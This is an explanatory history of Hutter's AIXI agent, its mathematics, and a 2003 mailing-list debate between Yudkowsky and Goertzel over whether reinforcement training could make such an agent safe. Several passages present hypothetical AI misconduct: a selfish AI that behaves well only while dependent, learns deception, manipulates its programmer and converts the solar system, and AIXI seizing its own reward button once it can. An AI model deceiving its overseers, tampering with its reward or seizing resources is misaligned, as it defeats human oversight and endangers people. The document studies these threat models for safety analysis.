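# AIXI in early Singularity Institute thinking and the founding of DeepMind

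## AIXI, the Singularity Institute and the people in this history

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn any computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, published it in March 2000. No computer can run it, since the definition assumes unlimited computing power. That July, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit concerned with machines far more intelligent than people. Over the next decade, Yudkowsky and the people who argued with him on mailing lists and blogs used AIXI as their exact example of such a machine. One of them, Shane Legg, wrote a doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

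Hutter's first account of AIXI was a 62-page report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The bibliography of *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists Munich as the report's place of origin. By December 2000 Hutter was at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, where he released a 13-page version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). A European machine-learning conference published it the following year.

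### Agent, environment and reward

Hutter began from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from a signal of success or failure. In each cycle, the program, called the agent, sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. A chess environment could give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. The agent's only task is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

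*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrated the cycle with a coin game. The player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess (0, 1 or 2) is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, another guess may win more often, and an intelligent player would eventually notice this and switch.

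They put the goal into a number because building in a fixed goal limits an agent to one task, and explaining the goal in words requires an agent that already understands language. Animal trainers avoid both problems by handing out food. The animal's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick. A numerical reward is just as flexible, but the agent is never told what its trainer wants and has to infer it from the number. Much of the later dispute over AIXI's safety stems from this.

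### From prediction to action

Suppose first that the agent knows the exact probability of each possible response from its environment, as a backgammon player knows the odds of the dice. The agent can then use decision theory to choose its actions. It looks through all possible futures, assumes that it will make the best choice at each of its own turns, averages over the environment's possible responses according to their probabilities, and takes the first action in the best plan. This is routine with enough computing power, but an agent in a new world does not know the probabilities.

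Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop at which AI began as a field, had an answer to this for the case of pure prediction. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, and use coin flips to write its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string of data $x$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

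The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$ (the star stands for whatever comes after). The length of $p$ in bits is $\ell(p)$, and $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that $\ell(p)$ coin flips produce that program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The formula thus includes every explanation that fits the data but gives shorter ones more weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor.

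Legg and Hutter use the example of an intelligence test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the data, so the reason to prefer 10 is that the rule $2k$ is simpler. The Solomonoff prior turns this preference into a ratio of weights.

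Predictions made with the prior also become accurate quickly. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a sequence comes from an unknown but computable probability distribution, the squared differences between the prior's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum, even over an infinite sequence. The bound on this sum grows only in proportion to the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. For example, a predictor using the prior would soon predict the digits of π correctly after seeing the first ones.

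Prediction alone does not make an agent, because a forecaster's guesses leave the weather as it was. Hutter's step was to take the decision-theoretic planner, remove the known probabilities and put a version of the Solomonoff prior in their place, one in which programs respond to actions. He first wrote the result as AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that denotes the prior, and AIXI is the same name in Latin letters. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave the whole definition in one line:

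$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for action, observation and reward, and each letter's subscript is its cycle. The present cycle is $k$ and the agent's last cycle is $m$. Each $q$ is a program that represents a possible environment, taking actions as input and producing observations and rewards as output.

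The line is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum collects the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$, and adds up their weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The first $k-1$ of those cycles have already happened, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs that don't reproduce them. The total weight measures how plausible one particular future is, and the bracket $(r_k + \cdots + r_m)$ is the reward AIXI would collect in it. Each $\sum$ further to the left averages over what the environment might do in a cycle, and each $\max$ picks the agent's best action. They alternate because the agent sees each observation before it acts again. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself, whereas $\max$ would return its value.

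Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit AIXI's history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, although in fact infinitely many always do. Their weights are $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024, and $2^{-13}$, or 1/8192, so the shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one. AIXI can go left or right, it observes only its reward, and the two programs predict different rewards for going right.

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
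|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 13 bits | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If this is the last cycle of AIXI's life, left scores 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 and right scores 8 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.0 = 4.2. AIXI goes left. (Dividing both scores by 9 would turn them into expected rewards of 0.50 and about 0.47, without any change in the choice.)

With two cycles, AIXI goes right first. Going left first brings 0.5 under either program, so it doesn't reveal which is true. The best second move is then left again, for a total of 9.0. Going right first scores only 4.2, but the reward will be either 0.4 or 1.0, which eliminates one of the programs. If A remains, AIXI goes left in the second cycle and collects 0.5. If B remains, it goes right again and collects 1.0. The second cycle is therefore worth 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 5.0, and the total is 9.2. The formula has no term for curiosity, but AIXI still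 experiments, because going right lowers the first cycle's score by 0.3 and the information it gains raises the second's by 0.5.

If program B were one bit longer, at 14 bits, the ratio would be 16 to 1 and the totals would be 17.0 for left and 16.4 for right, so AIXI would instead stay with left, the option it knows. Program lengths depend on the choice of the machine $U$, and critics later objected to this dependence.

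The other free choice is the lifetime $m$. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition he finished in 2003, Hutter (2007) considered making it infinite and found a problem. In an environment where only holidays bring reward, $k$ days of unbroken work might earn $k^2$ days of holiday, so that 10 days earn 100 and 20 days earn 400. An agent with a known last day works for a while and then stops. An agent with no last day can always do better by working one more day, so it never takes the holiday and gets no reward.

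### What Hutter proved, and what AIXI would cost

The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent began as a conjecture. In the December 2000 paper, Hutter wrote only that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. He called this his main claim. He argued by analogy that because the Solomonoff prior predicts about as well as any predictor can, an agent built on it should do about as well as any agent can.

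The analogy fails in one respect, as Hutter himself showed with a counterexample. An agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a heaven of endless reward and the other to a hell with none, and it cannot come back through either. An agent that already knows the environment picks the right door, but one that has to learn from experience can only guess. Whichever door it picks will be the wrong one either in this environment or in a second one with the doors exchanged. No general agent can avoid the risk that one bad action will forfeit all its future reward, whereas a forecaster loses only one mark for a bad prediction.

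The theorems Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) allow for such cases. The first shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that any agent that does better than AIXI in one computable environment must do worse in another.

The second theorem concerns long-run learning by agents built like AIXI, but with the weighted sum restricted to a chosen class of environments. If some single policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class, then the agent's average reward does too. Such a policy exists for many standard classes of problems, including sequence prediction, classification and bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. None exists for the class of all computable environments, which includes the two doors. People who say that AIXI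 converges to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can are referring to this result, though strictly it applies to a family of agents of which AIXI is the broadest member.

In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) openly acknowledged that the two theorems leave much unresolved. Many agents may be Pareto optimal, and the property does not rule out that all general agents usually perform badly (theorems from 2015 weakened it much further). The convergence result gives no speed. Legg illustrated this with a wall of buttons, only one of which ever gives a reward. Specifying which of a million buttons it is takes about 20 bits, and a predictor's total error would grow in line with that number of bits. An agent that has to press the buttons one by one may need on the order of $2^{20}$ tries, or about a million. A cleverer design would not help, since every general agent is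 in the same position.

AIXI is also impossible to compute, no matter how fast the computer. The formula depends on which programs will print a given string of observations, and no procedure can always distinguish a program that runs for a very long time before printing anything from one that runs forever without printing. A program can make better and better guesses at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could ever be sure that it had settled.

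Hutter therefore defined a computable relative, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps in each cycle. These programs are candidate agents, unlike AIXI's programs, which are candidate worlds. Each proposes an action and estimates the future reward it could obtain. AIXItl admits a program only if a formal proof shows that it never overestimates this reward, so even a program that acts well is excluded if it lacks such a proof. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, as measured by these justified estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any single program that satisfies the length and time limits and has a short enough proof.

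Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. A program length limit of 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 letters of plain text, allows up to $2^{1000}$ programs, a number with 302 digits. Before the first cycle, AIXItl must also check every possible proof up to some maximum length. Because the proofs are longer than the programs, this takes far more steps than running the programs. AIXItl shows that a computable machine of this kind can exist in principle, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to running one in practice.

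### A score for every agent

If AIXI is the most intelligent agent, there ought to be a scale on which it comes top. Legg and Hutter reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their universal intelligence measure puts this into symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

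Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is $\pi$'s expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A total reward of 1 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits adds 1/1024 to an agent's score, eight times as much as the same reward in an environment with a complexity of 13 bits.

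Legg and Hutter tried the measure on some familiar cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it earns reward in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. AIXI has the maximum score by construction, because the measure descends from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well humans would score, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses, and a person might do no better across arbitrary environments than some learning algorithms.

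Nobody can compute $K$, so the measure defines intelligence but can't be used to test for it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test, arguing that researchers can't reliably measure progress without a precise definition. Legg was by then at DeepMind. The weighting by simplicity has remained contentious. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

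The score does not depend on what the rewards stand for. An agent that earns its reward by curing people and one that earns it by poisoning them rank equally if their environments are equally simple. This is reasonable for a measure of ability, but it means that a very high score is not evidence of good behaviour.

### The Singularity Institute and its forums

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no formal education after high school. As a teenager he wrote about the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves would soon far surpass human intelligence. He argued about it on the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts had discussed future technology since 1991. In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organization. He founded the Singularity Institute two months later and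 for years was nearly its whole research staff. In 2001 he published a long essay, *Creating Friendly AI*. Friendly AI was his name for a superintelligent machine whose goals are reliably good for people, and he argued that its builders might get only one attempt.

In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute $100,000, and that year the institute began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. AIXI was part of the institute's research as well as its arguments. At various times between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky worked with Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc on technical problems that included AIXI-like designs. They published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to help AI advance faster than work on its safety.

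Most of the debate took place on four forums. In 2000 Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list for people already at ease with the idea of superintelligence. Ben Goertzel ran the AGI list for people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Its members discussed AIXI early on, and Hutter linked to their exchanges from 2002 and 2003 on the web page for his December 2000 paper. The blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who posted almost daily. Yudkowsky's posts there grew into LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009. The participants wrote in public and mostly under their own names, so it is still possible to tell who held which view and when.

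Hutter took little part in these quarrels, though they were often about his theory. Legg, a New Zealander, did his doctoral research at IDSIA from about 2004 and wrote on both mailing lists. He already knew the theory well, having proofread Hutter's 2003 exposition. Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, but he became one of Yudkowsky's most persistent opponents on how dangerous AI work was. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) and proposed that such machines learn from rewards for human happiness.

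The circle was small. For example, the 2007 volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, contains both Hutter's long exposition of AIXI and a chapter by Yudkowsky on how a general intelligence might be organized.

### Why an unlimited agent appealed

People who expected superintelligence in 2000 had no example to study. The strongest programs played chess, and arguments about far more capable ones tended to rest on analogies with humans or on science fiction. Faster computers would not obviously have helped. Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but leave driving a car as hard as before, because nobody had stated precisely what problem a driver solves. He proposed AIXI as such a statement and described what remained as "(mere) computational questions".

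His treatment of secret codes shows how radical the separation is. To read a message encrypted with RSA, an eavesdropper must factor an enormous number, which may take an ordinary computer longer than anyone can wait. The task is easy for AIXI because the decoding rule is a short program, which AIXI can find from very little data, and computing time does not count. Ignoring computing time was an advantage for someone who wanted to know what intelligence would do once it was no longer scarce, because it removed every limit except lack of information, though critics could fairly call it unrealistic.

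Because AIXI is precisely defined, a claim about its behaviour is a mathematical statement that may be true or false. Hutter hoped that the theory would eventually give definite answers to social questions, including whether a superintelligence such as AIXI would be benign towards people or would kill or enslave them. AIXI also appealed to those who feared the second answer, because if an agent with infinite computing power still behaves disastrously, the cause cannot be a lack of intelligence. The fault must lie in its design, either in the goal or in the way the agent relates to the world.

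Yudkowsky (2015) compared AIXI's role in agent theory to that of the perfect rolling sphere in elementary physics. Real objects are never perfect spheres, he wrote, but a student who cannot picture one will not get far with anything more complicated. He said AIXI could solve any ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilization could solve, and he used it as a standard illustration of how a machine might seize control of its own reward signal. He wrote this fifteen years after Hutter's report, so it is evidence of how he came to use AIXI, not of his first reaction to it.

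The method's obvious weakness is that a proof about AIXI may not apply to anything engineers will build, because even enormous computers are finite and must rely on shortcuts that AIXI does not need. Hutter granted that practical systems would need many special-purpose methods. Legg reported in 2008 that attempts to scale the theory down had not yet produced algorithms that mainstream researchers used, and that its main use so far was as a tool for studying the mathematical properties of superintelligent machines. He wrote that AIXI was still little known in universities, though it had excited the artificial general intelligence community. He also found considerable confusion about it in that community, partly because the published accounts were hard for non-mathematicians to follow.

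## The 2003 mailing-list argument over whether AIXI would be safe

Legg had seen some of that confusion himself. In February 2003 he took part in an argument on the AGI list (not SL4) in which Yudkowsky claimed that AIXItl, a bounded variant of AIXI, would fail at some physically realizable tasks that people solve easily. Yudkowsky also claimed that a plausible plan for teaching an AI morals, if tried on AIXI, would seem to work until the machine killed everyone. His real concern was Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente and meant to teach it morals in roughly that way.

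### Goertzel's reading of Hutter

Goertzel had explained AIXI to the AGI list in early November 2002. Hutter kept extracts from the discussion on his website under the title *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. In them, Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but adds that the details of the definition matter little. If intelligence means maximizing some quantity through behaviour, whatever that quantity is, he argues that AIXI is as intelligent as possible and that AIXItl does as well as any program up to a given length, within constant factors. He concludes that building a general intelligence is basically a problem of saving time and memory.

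He did not think anyone should build AIXItl, because its search takes too long, and he called the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". But he sketched a simple machine of the same type. A data store records everything the system senses along with its internal states, and a main program controls its behaviour. A metaprogram searches all programs below some length for the one that should score highest, based on the record, and installs it as the new main program.

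James Rogers, another member of the list, liked Hutter's work but found it subtly misleading. He said it rested on unstated assumptions that he knew to be wrong, but that he was not free to say which ones. In the extracts, a participant also estimates that the computation needed for the search, though exponential, might be small enough for human-level AI on ordinary silicon, which made AIXI's safety a practical question for anyone who believed it.

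Hutter's long exposition of the theory, which includes an optimality theorem for AIXItl, is dated 17 January 2003, a few weeks before the argument. On Goertzel's reading of the theory, AIXItl's only flaw was the amount of computation it required. Yudkowsky's claim about easy tasks contradicted this, and Goertzel replied that he neither saw nor believed it.

### A machine that seems to learn morals

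Yudkowsky began by summarising Goertzel's position as he understood it: programmers learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, giving it feedback on moral questions and reinforcing the right behaviour. Nobody can work out an elaborate theory in advance, in this view, and an informal one is good enough to start with. Goertzel said the summary was almost right but left out how uncertain he was. He was open to finding, as the work went on, that a systematic theory was necessary.

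Yudkowsky thought this openness would not help, because Goertzel was relying on experience to tell him whether he needed a theory, and some mistakes give no warning until it is too late. Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who believes that all morality is enlightened self-interest and that AIs improve slowly and steadily. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. The young AI depends on the programmer and cannot resist, so it cooperates, and everything the programmer sees confirms the theory.

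In Yudkowsky's story, the AI passes a certain level of intelligence and works out that the programmer is wrong on both points. It would gain more by turning people into computing hardware than by trading with them, and its intelligence is growing much faster than the programmer expects. By then it understands deception, because explaining why selfish agents cooperate requires explaining how they cheat. It offers to design a much better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has converted the whole solar system into computing matter. Yudkowsky added that he had written "a year" as a concession to Goertzel, who expected AIs to improve more slowly than Yudkowsky did.

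This AI is not AIXI, and the story is only as convincing as its assumptions about fast self-improvement. Yudkowsky therefore made Goertzel an offer. If Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's own strategy, practised on AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and that Goertzel had failed to notice, Goertzel would count this as a practice loss and accept that he was not yet ready to create a machine more intelligent than people. He would not have to stop work on Novamente.

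AIXI's definition shows how such a demonstration would go. Suppose trainers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something kind. In some of the programs that fit its history, reward comes from kindness, while in others it comes from the button being pressed, by anyone and for any reason. As long as the trainers control the button, kindness is the best action under both kinds of program. The best actions differ only once AIXI can get at the button itself, and until then the trainers' records show only good behaviour. Kindness was never AIXI's goal, because the formula maximises only the sum of the rewards. Whether AIXI would take the button, and what it would do to the people in its way, became a separate dispute.

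The demonstration does not depend on a sudden jump in intelligence, because AIXI is as intelligent on its first cycle as it will ever be. Only its knowledge and opportunities change. This makes AIXI a cleaner example than the selfish AI, whose programmer might have noticed how fast it was improving.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted a fully defined system

Yudkowsky had found that when an AI design existed only as a set of intuitions, people could escape any objection to it. When he told Hibbard that reinforcement alone would not make a machine safe, Hibbard, by Yudkowsky's account, replied that he was forgetting the temporal credit assignment algorithm, the part of a learning system that works out which earlier actions led to a later reward. A designer whose system is unfinished can always answer an objection by adding another part like this.

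AIXI is defined by a fixed formula, so nothing can be added to it. The formula already gives every action exactly the credit it deserves, because it compares whole futures and adds up the rewards in each. If the plan still ends in disaster, better credit assignment can't be the remedy. Yudkowsky called AIXI an "acid test" of people's intuitions. If someone approved of AIXI based on the same intuitions that made them approve of Novamente, he could show that those intuitions were wrong, and nobody could reply that a future version would be different.

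Yudkowsky also proposed that Goertzel test his understanding by taking any mental ability he had programmed, in Novamente or his earlier system Webmind, and asking whether he could see at once how it arises in AIXI. Yudkowsky expected that Goertzel could, and that he would have to guess only about abilities he did not really understand. By the same reasoning, a designer who could not find the deadly structure in AIXI did not know how to build safe structure into Novamente.

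The last step does not follow, because a person might understand one complicated system well after years of work on it and still miss a consequence of an unfamiliar formula on a busy afternoon. Goertzel made this point. He said he had not thought hard about AIXI, was typing at about 90 words a minute between other jobs, and had to leave within half an hour for a meeting about funding. What he noticed or missed in spare moments was little evidence of what his team would notice in Novamente, which they knew far better. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI either, but had spotted what he called three basic differences as soon as he read the definition. He added that being too tired to think about a danger does not reduce it.

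But a weaker version of the argument still holds. If training fails to make AIXI safe, then feedback and observed good behaviour aren't enough to make a machine safe, however intelligent it is. Anyone who expects the same training to work on another system therefore has to name the feature AIXI lacks that makes the difference, which Goertzel had not done for Novamente.

### The task meant to defeat AIXItl

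Yudkowsky said the task that AIXItl was supposed to fail had to be fair, physically realizable and similar to important real-world situations. People had to be able to solve it by a kind of reasoning that AIXItl could not use. Success also had to bring more reward, so that nobody could say AIXItl had failed only by human moral standards.

Legg guessed that the task involved Gödel statements. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that a given formal system cannot prove, provided the system is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic. Legg suggested giving AIXI a series of mathematical hypotheses, including some Gödel statements, and rewarding it for each one it correctly judged true or false. He doubted this guess because it sounded too much like Roger Penrose, the physicist who argues that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no computer can.

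Legg's task was not what Yudkowsky had in mind, and he thought AIXItl would beat people at it. By Gödel's theorem, *if* the system is consistent, then the statement is true but the system can't prove it. A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. People are also confident that the system is consistent because they have never found a contradiction, which is ordinary learning from experience. AIXItl learns from experience too. It would probably start with something like standard mathematical logic, lose reward on a Gödel statement, and move to a more complicated rule that gave the right answer. Eventually it would reproduce whatever method the examiner used to mark the answers.

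People, however, might do badly. Someone who had correctly answered "true" to a long run of Gödel statements would probably say it again out of habit. An examiner could then present a statement that amounts to "you will never call this statement true", and the person would make it false by calling it true.

Yudkowsky's example was the prisoner's dilemma, played against an exact copy of oneself. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With illustrative payoffs, a player receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, and 0 for cooperating while the other defects.

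| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the player treats the copy's behaviour as a fixed fact about the world and gives it a probability $p$ of cooperating. Cooperating then earns $3p$ on average, and defecting earns $5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$. Defecting is better by 2 for any $p$, so the player defects. The copy makes the same calculation and defects too, so each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

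But two exact copies in identical situations make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 for both and 2 for both, and a player who realizes this cooperates. If the copy makes the same choice only with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ and defecting earns $2q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 3q$, so cooperating is still better whenever $q$ is above 5/6.

The principle behind this, which Yudkowsky called the Golden Law, is that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, not only in its own body. The principle doesn't require concern for others; a selfish player cooperates with its copy because 3 is more than 2. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had earlier argued for a related idea he called superrationality.

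Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out on the AGI list that game theorists generally do not accept superrationality as a principle of choice. Yudkowsky told Dai that Dai himself had already stated the right rule, which is to weight each possible state of the world by its probability *given the choice*. For a player facing an exact copy, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects. The two were also debating on the extropians list that month, where Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, replied to Yudkowsky's view that choices still matter if every possible universe exists, so long as they affect how common happy experiences are compared with unhappy ones.

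### Could AIXItl learn to cooperate with its copy?

The supposed obstacle is that AIXItl can't recognize the copy as a copy. AIXItl takes far more steps in each cycle than it allows any program it considers, so none of those programs can contain a working model of it. AIXI has the same problem because it is incomputable and considers only computable worlds. A person facing a copy can think "that is me over there", but neither AIXI nor AIXItl has a hypothesis that expresses this exactly.

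Yet AIXI can predict what its copy will do without an exact model of it. Since the programs in AIXI's formula receive its actions as input, a very short program can print "the other player did the same as you". It can do this without containing a model of AIXI, just as a person can learn how a mirror works without a model of the human brain. AIXI cooperates if it gives this program enough weight.

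Consider a repeated game with just two hypotheses. Under the first, the copy always matches AIXI's move. Under the second, it always defects. Let $e$ be the share of the weight on matching, and suppose that $n$ rounds remain. Defecting throughout earns $2n$ under either hypothesis and teaches AIXI nothing. Cooperating once earns 3 if the copy matches and 0 if it doesn't, and shows AIXI which hypothesis is true. It can then take 3 a round from a matching copy and 2 a round from one that always defects. The total is

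$$3e + (n-1)\,\bigl(3e + 2(1-e)\bigr),$$

which is more than $2n$ whenever $e$ is above $2/(n+2)$. In the last round AIXI cooperates only if matching has more than two thirds of the weight. With 19 rounds left, 10% is enough, because cooperating scores 38.1 and defecting scores 38.

The copy runs the same calculation on the same history, so it makes the same experiment in the same round. When AIXI tries cooperating, it sees the copy cooperate and drops the hypothesis that the copy always defects. If AIXI later tests whether the copy now cooperates unconditionally by defecting, the copy defects too, and AIXI drops that hypothesis as well. After each experiment, the simplest explanation left is that the copy matches AIXI's move. This is an argument about what is likely, not a proof, because the guarantees for AIXI assume a computable environment, and a world that contains another AIXI isn't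 computable. But AIXI's inability to model itself doesn't by itself stop it from learning to cooperate.

AIXItl accepts only programs with proved estimates, so it would also need a short enough proof that cooperating earns as much reward as it seems to. Such a proof might not exist, but that would be a weakness of the proof requirement, and AIXItl could have the same problem in games without copies.

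AIXI can also model an earlier event as depending on its later choice. In his reply to Dai, Yudkowsky mentioned Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. The money is there or not before the player chooses, but a program in AIXI's formula can read the choice before it outputs the box's contents, because AIXI hasn't seen inside. The same program structure works for a copy whose move is still hidden. Hutter's definition doesn't restrict AIXI to step-by-step simulations of physics in which its own action enters only at the moment it moves. That restriction would make the dependence much harder to express.

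Yudkowsky's claim is stronger if the two players play only once, since there are no earlier rounds to learn from. Even then, a fair comparison should give AIXI the same background as a human player. A person has spent years learning that identical machines behave identically. AIXI could learn that too, and with a camera, a mirror and some idle movements it could also learn that a certain machine moves when it does. It would still have to infer from these observations what the person can conclude directly from being told about the copying.

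Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for tasks in which the copies must do different things. Suppose that one sees a red lamp and the other a green one, and that both win if exactly one of them presses a button. A person might reason that red is the obvious colour for pressing, and that the copy will think the same. AIXI needs to know what it would itself do in the other room, which no simple matching rule can provide. If the task is repeated, the two machines may settle on a convention, but this is not guaranteed, since their histories now differ. Agents that learn in AIXI's way face this difficulty in general. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) states that such an agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

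The copy game weakens Goertzel's conclusion that only time and memory stand between AIXItl and a practical general intelligence. It does not refute Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, which compares AIXItl with other programs in the same environment. In the copy game, the environment changes with the player, because a person faces another person and AIXItl faces another AIXItl. The theorem does not cover situations like this, which depend on what the player is as well as on what it does.

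A later post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, supports Yudkowsky's claim with a game that doesn't involve copies. The player sees a random-looking string of 512 bits, presses a button marked 0 or 1, and then sees a 256-bit string from which a standard scrambling function produces the first one. Pressing 1 always earns a dollar. A person ignores the strings and presses 1. The post presents this as a game that AIXItl cannot learn, because no known fast program can work backwards from the first string to the second. AIXI can do so because it has unlimited time to try every possibility. If AIXItl does fail, it fails because its computation is limited, so the example does not count against AIXI.

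### Goertzel's case for learning by experiment

Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep and non-obvious problem, and said that Yudkowsky had done a great job of showing this. He also agreed that a silent failure could happen, but he had found no basis in Yudkowsky's writings for estimating, even roughly, how likely it was.

Goertzel expected moral theory to develop alongside experiments on working systems. He thought he would have to understand far more about general intelligence than he did in 2003 to know whether a systematic theory was necessary, and that he could gain this understanding only by building things. He was also not sure that anyone yet knew enough to write such a theory. Legg, with whom he also differed, expected to learn more from mathematics alone, but Goertzel thought mathematical theory would become really useful only once it developed alongside practical work.

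This is how most engineering has gone, and it is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a complete theory of machines that nobody has built. Its weak point is the one in Yudkowsky's story, where the machine behaves well because it is not yet powerful. How much this matters depends on how quickly machines improve. If they improve gradually, an AI that starts to deceive people will probably do it clumsily at first, and its builders can learn from catching it. If it goes quickly from depending on them to having overwhelming power, they may never see the clumsy stage. Yudkowsky knew that he and Goertzel disagreed about this, and AIXI couldn't settle the disagreement because it never improves its own design.

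Goertzel also complained that none of Yudkowsky's published writings had shown his main premise, that an AI had no significant chance of turning out moral by accident. Yudkowsky agreed. *Creating Friendly AI* was the public theory, but the premise came from work that he said would take a book to explain. In outline, he thought that human morality contains a critical string of information too long to arise by chance, so programmers would have to copy it from existing people or repeat the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision. He also thought that an AI with second-rate morals, one that at least left people alive, would be hardly any easier to build.

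Yudkowsky answered that someone who can't follow an expert's full reasoning can check the conclusions that are easier to explain, and use those to judge how far to trust the rest. He meant the copy game as one of these checks. He said he had looked at AIXI's definition and seen at once that it could not handle what he called Golden correlations, a concept he had explained to only two other people. Goertzel did not know the concept, but in Yudkowsky's view he could see from the example that there was a real theory behind it.

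The example is fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky understood decision theory. He had noticed that AIXI does not properly represent itself in its model of the world, and mathematicians later did a good deal of work on the consequences. His conclusion that AIXItl would therefore fail was less secure. Even if he was right, insight into the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence about the length of a critical string for morality, so Goertzel could reasonably have given him more credit on decision theory after the exchange without changing his own mind about Novamente.

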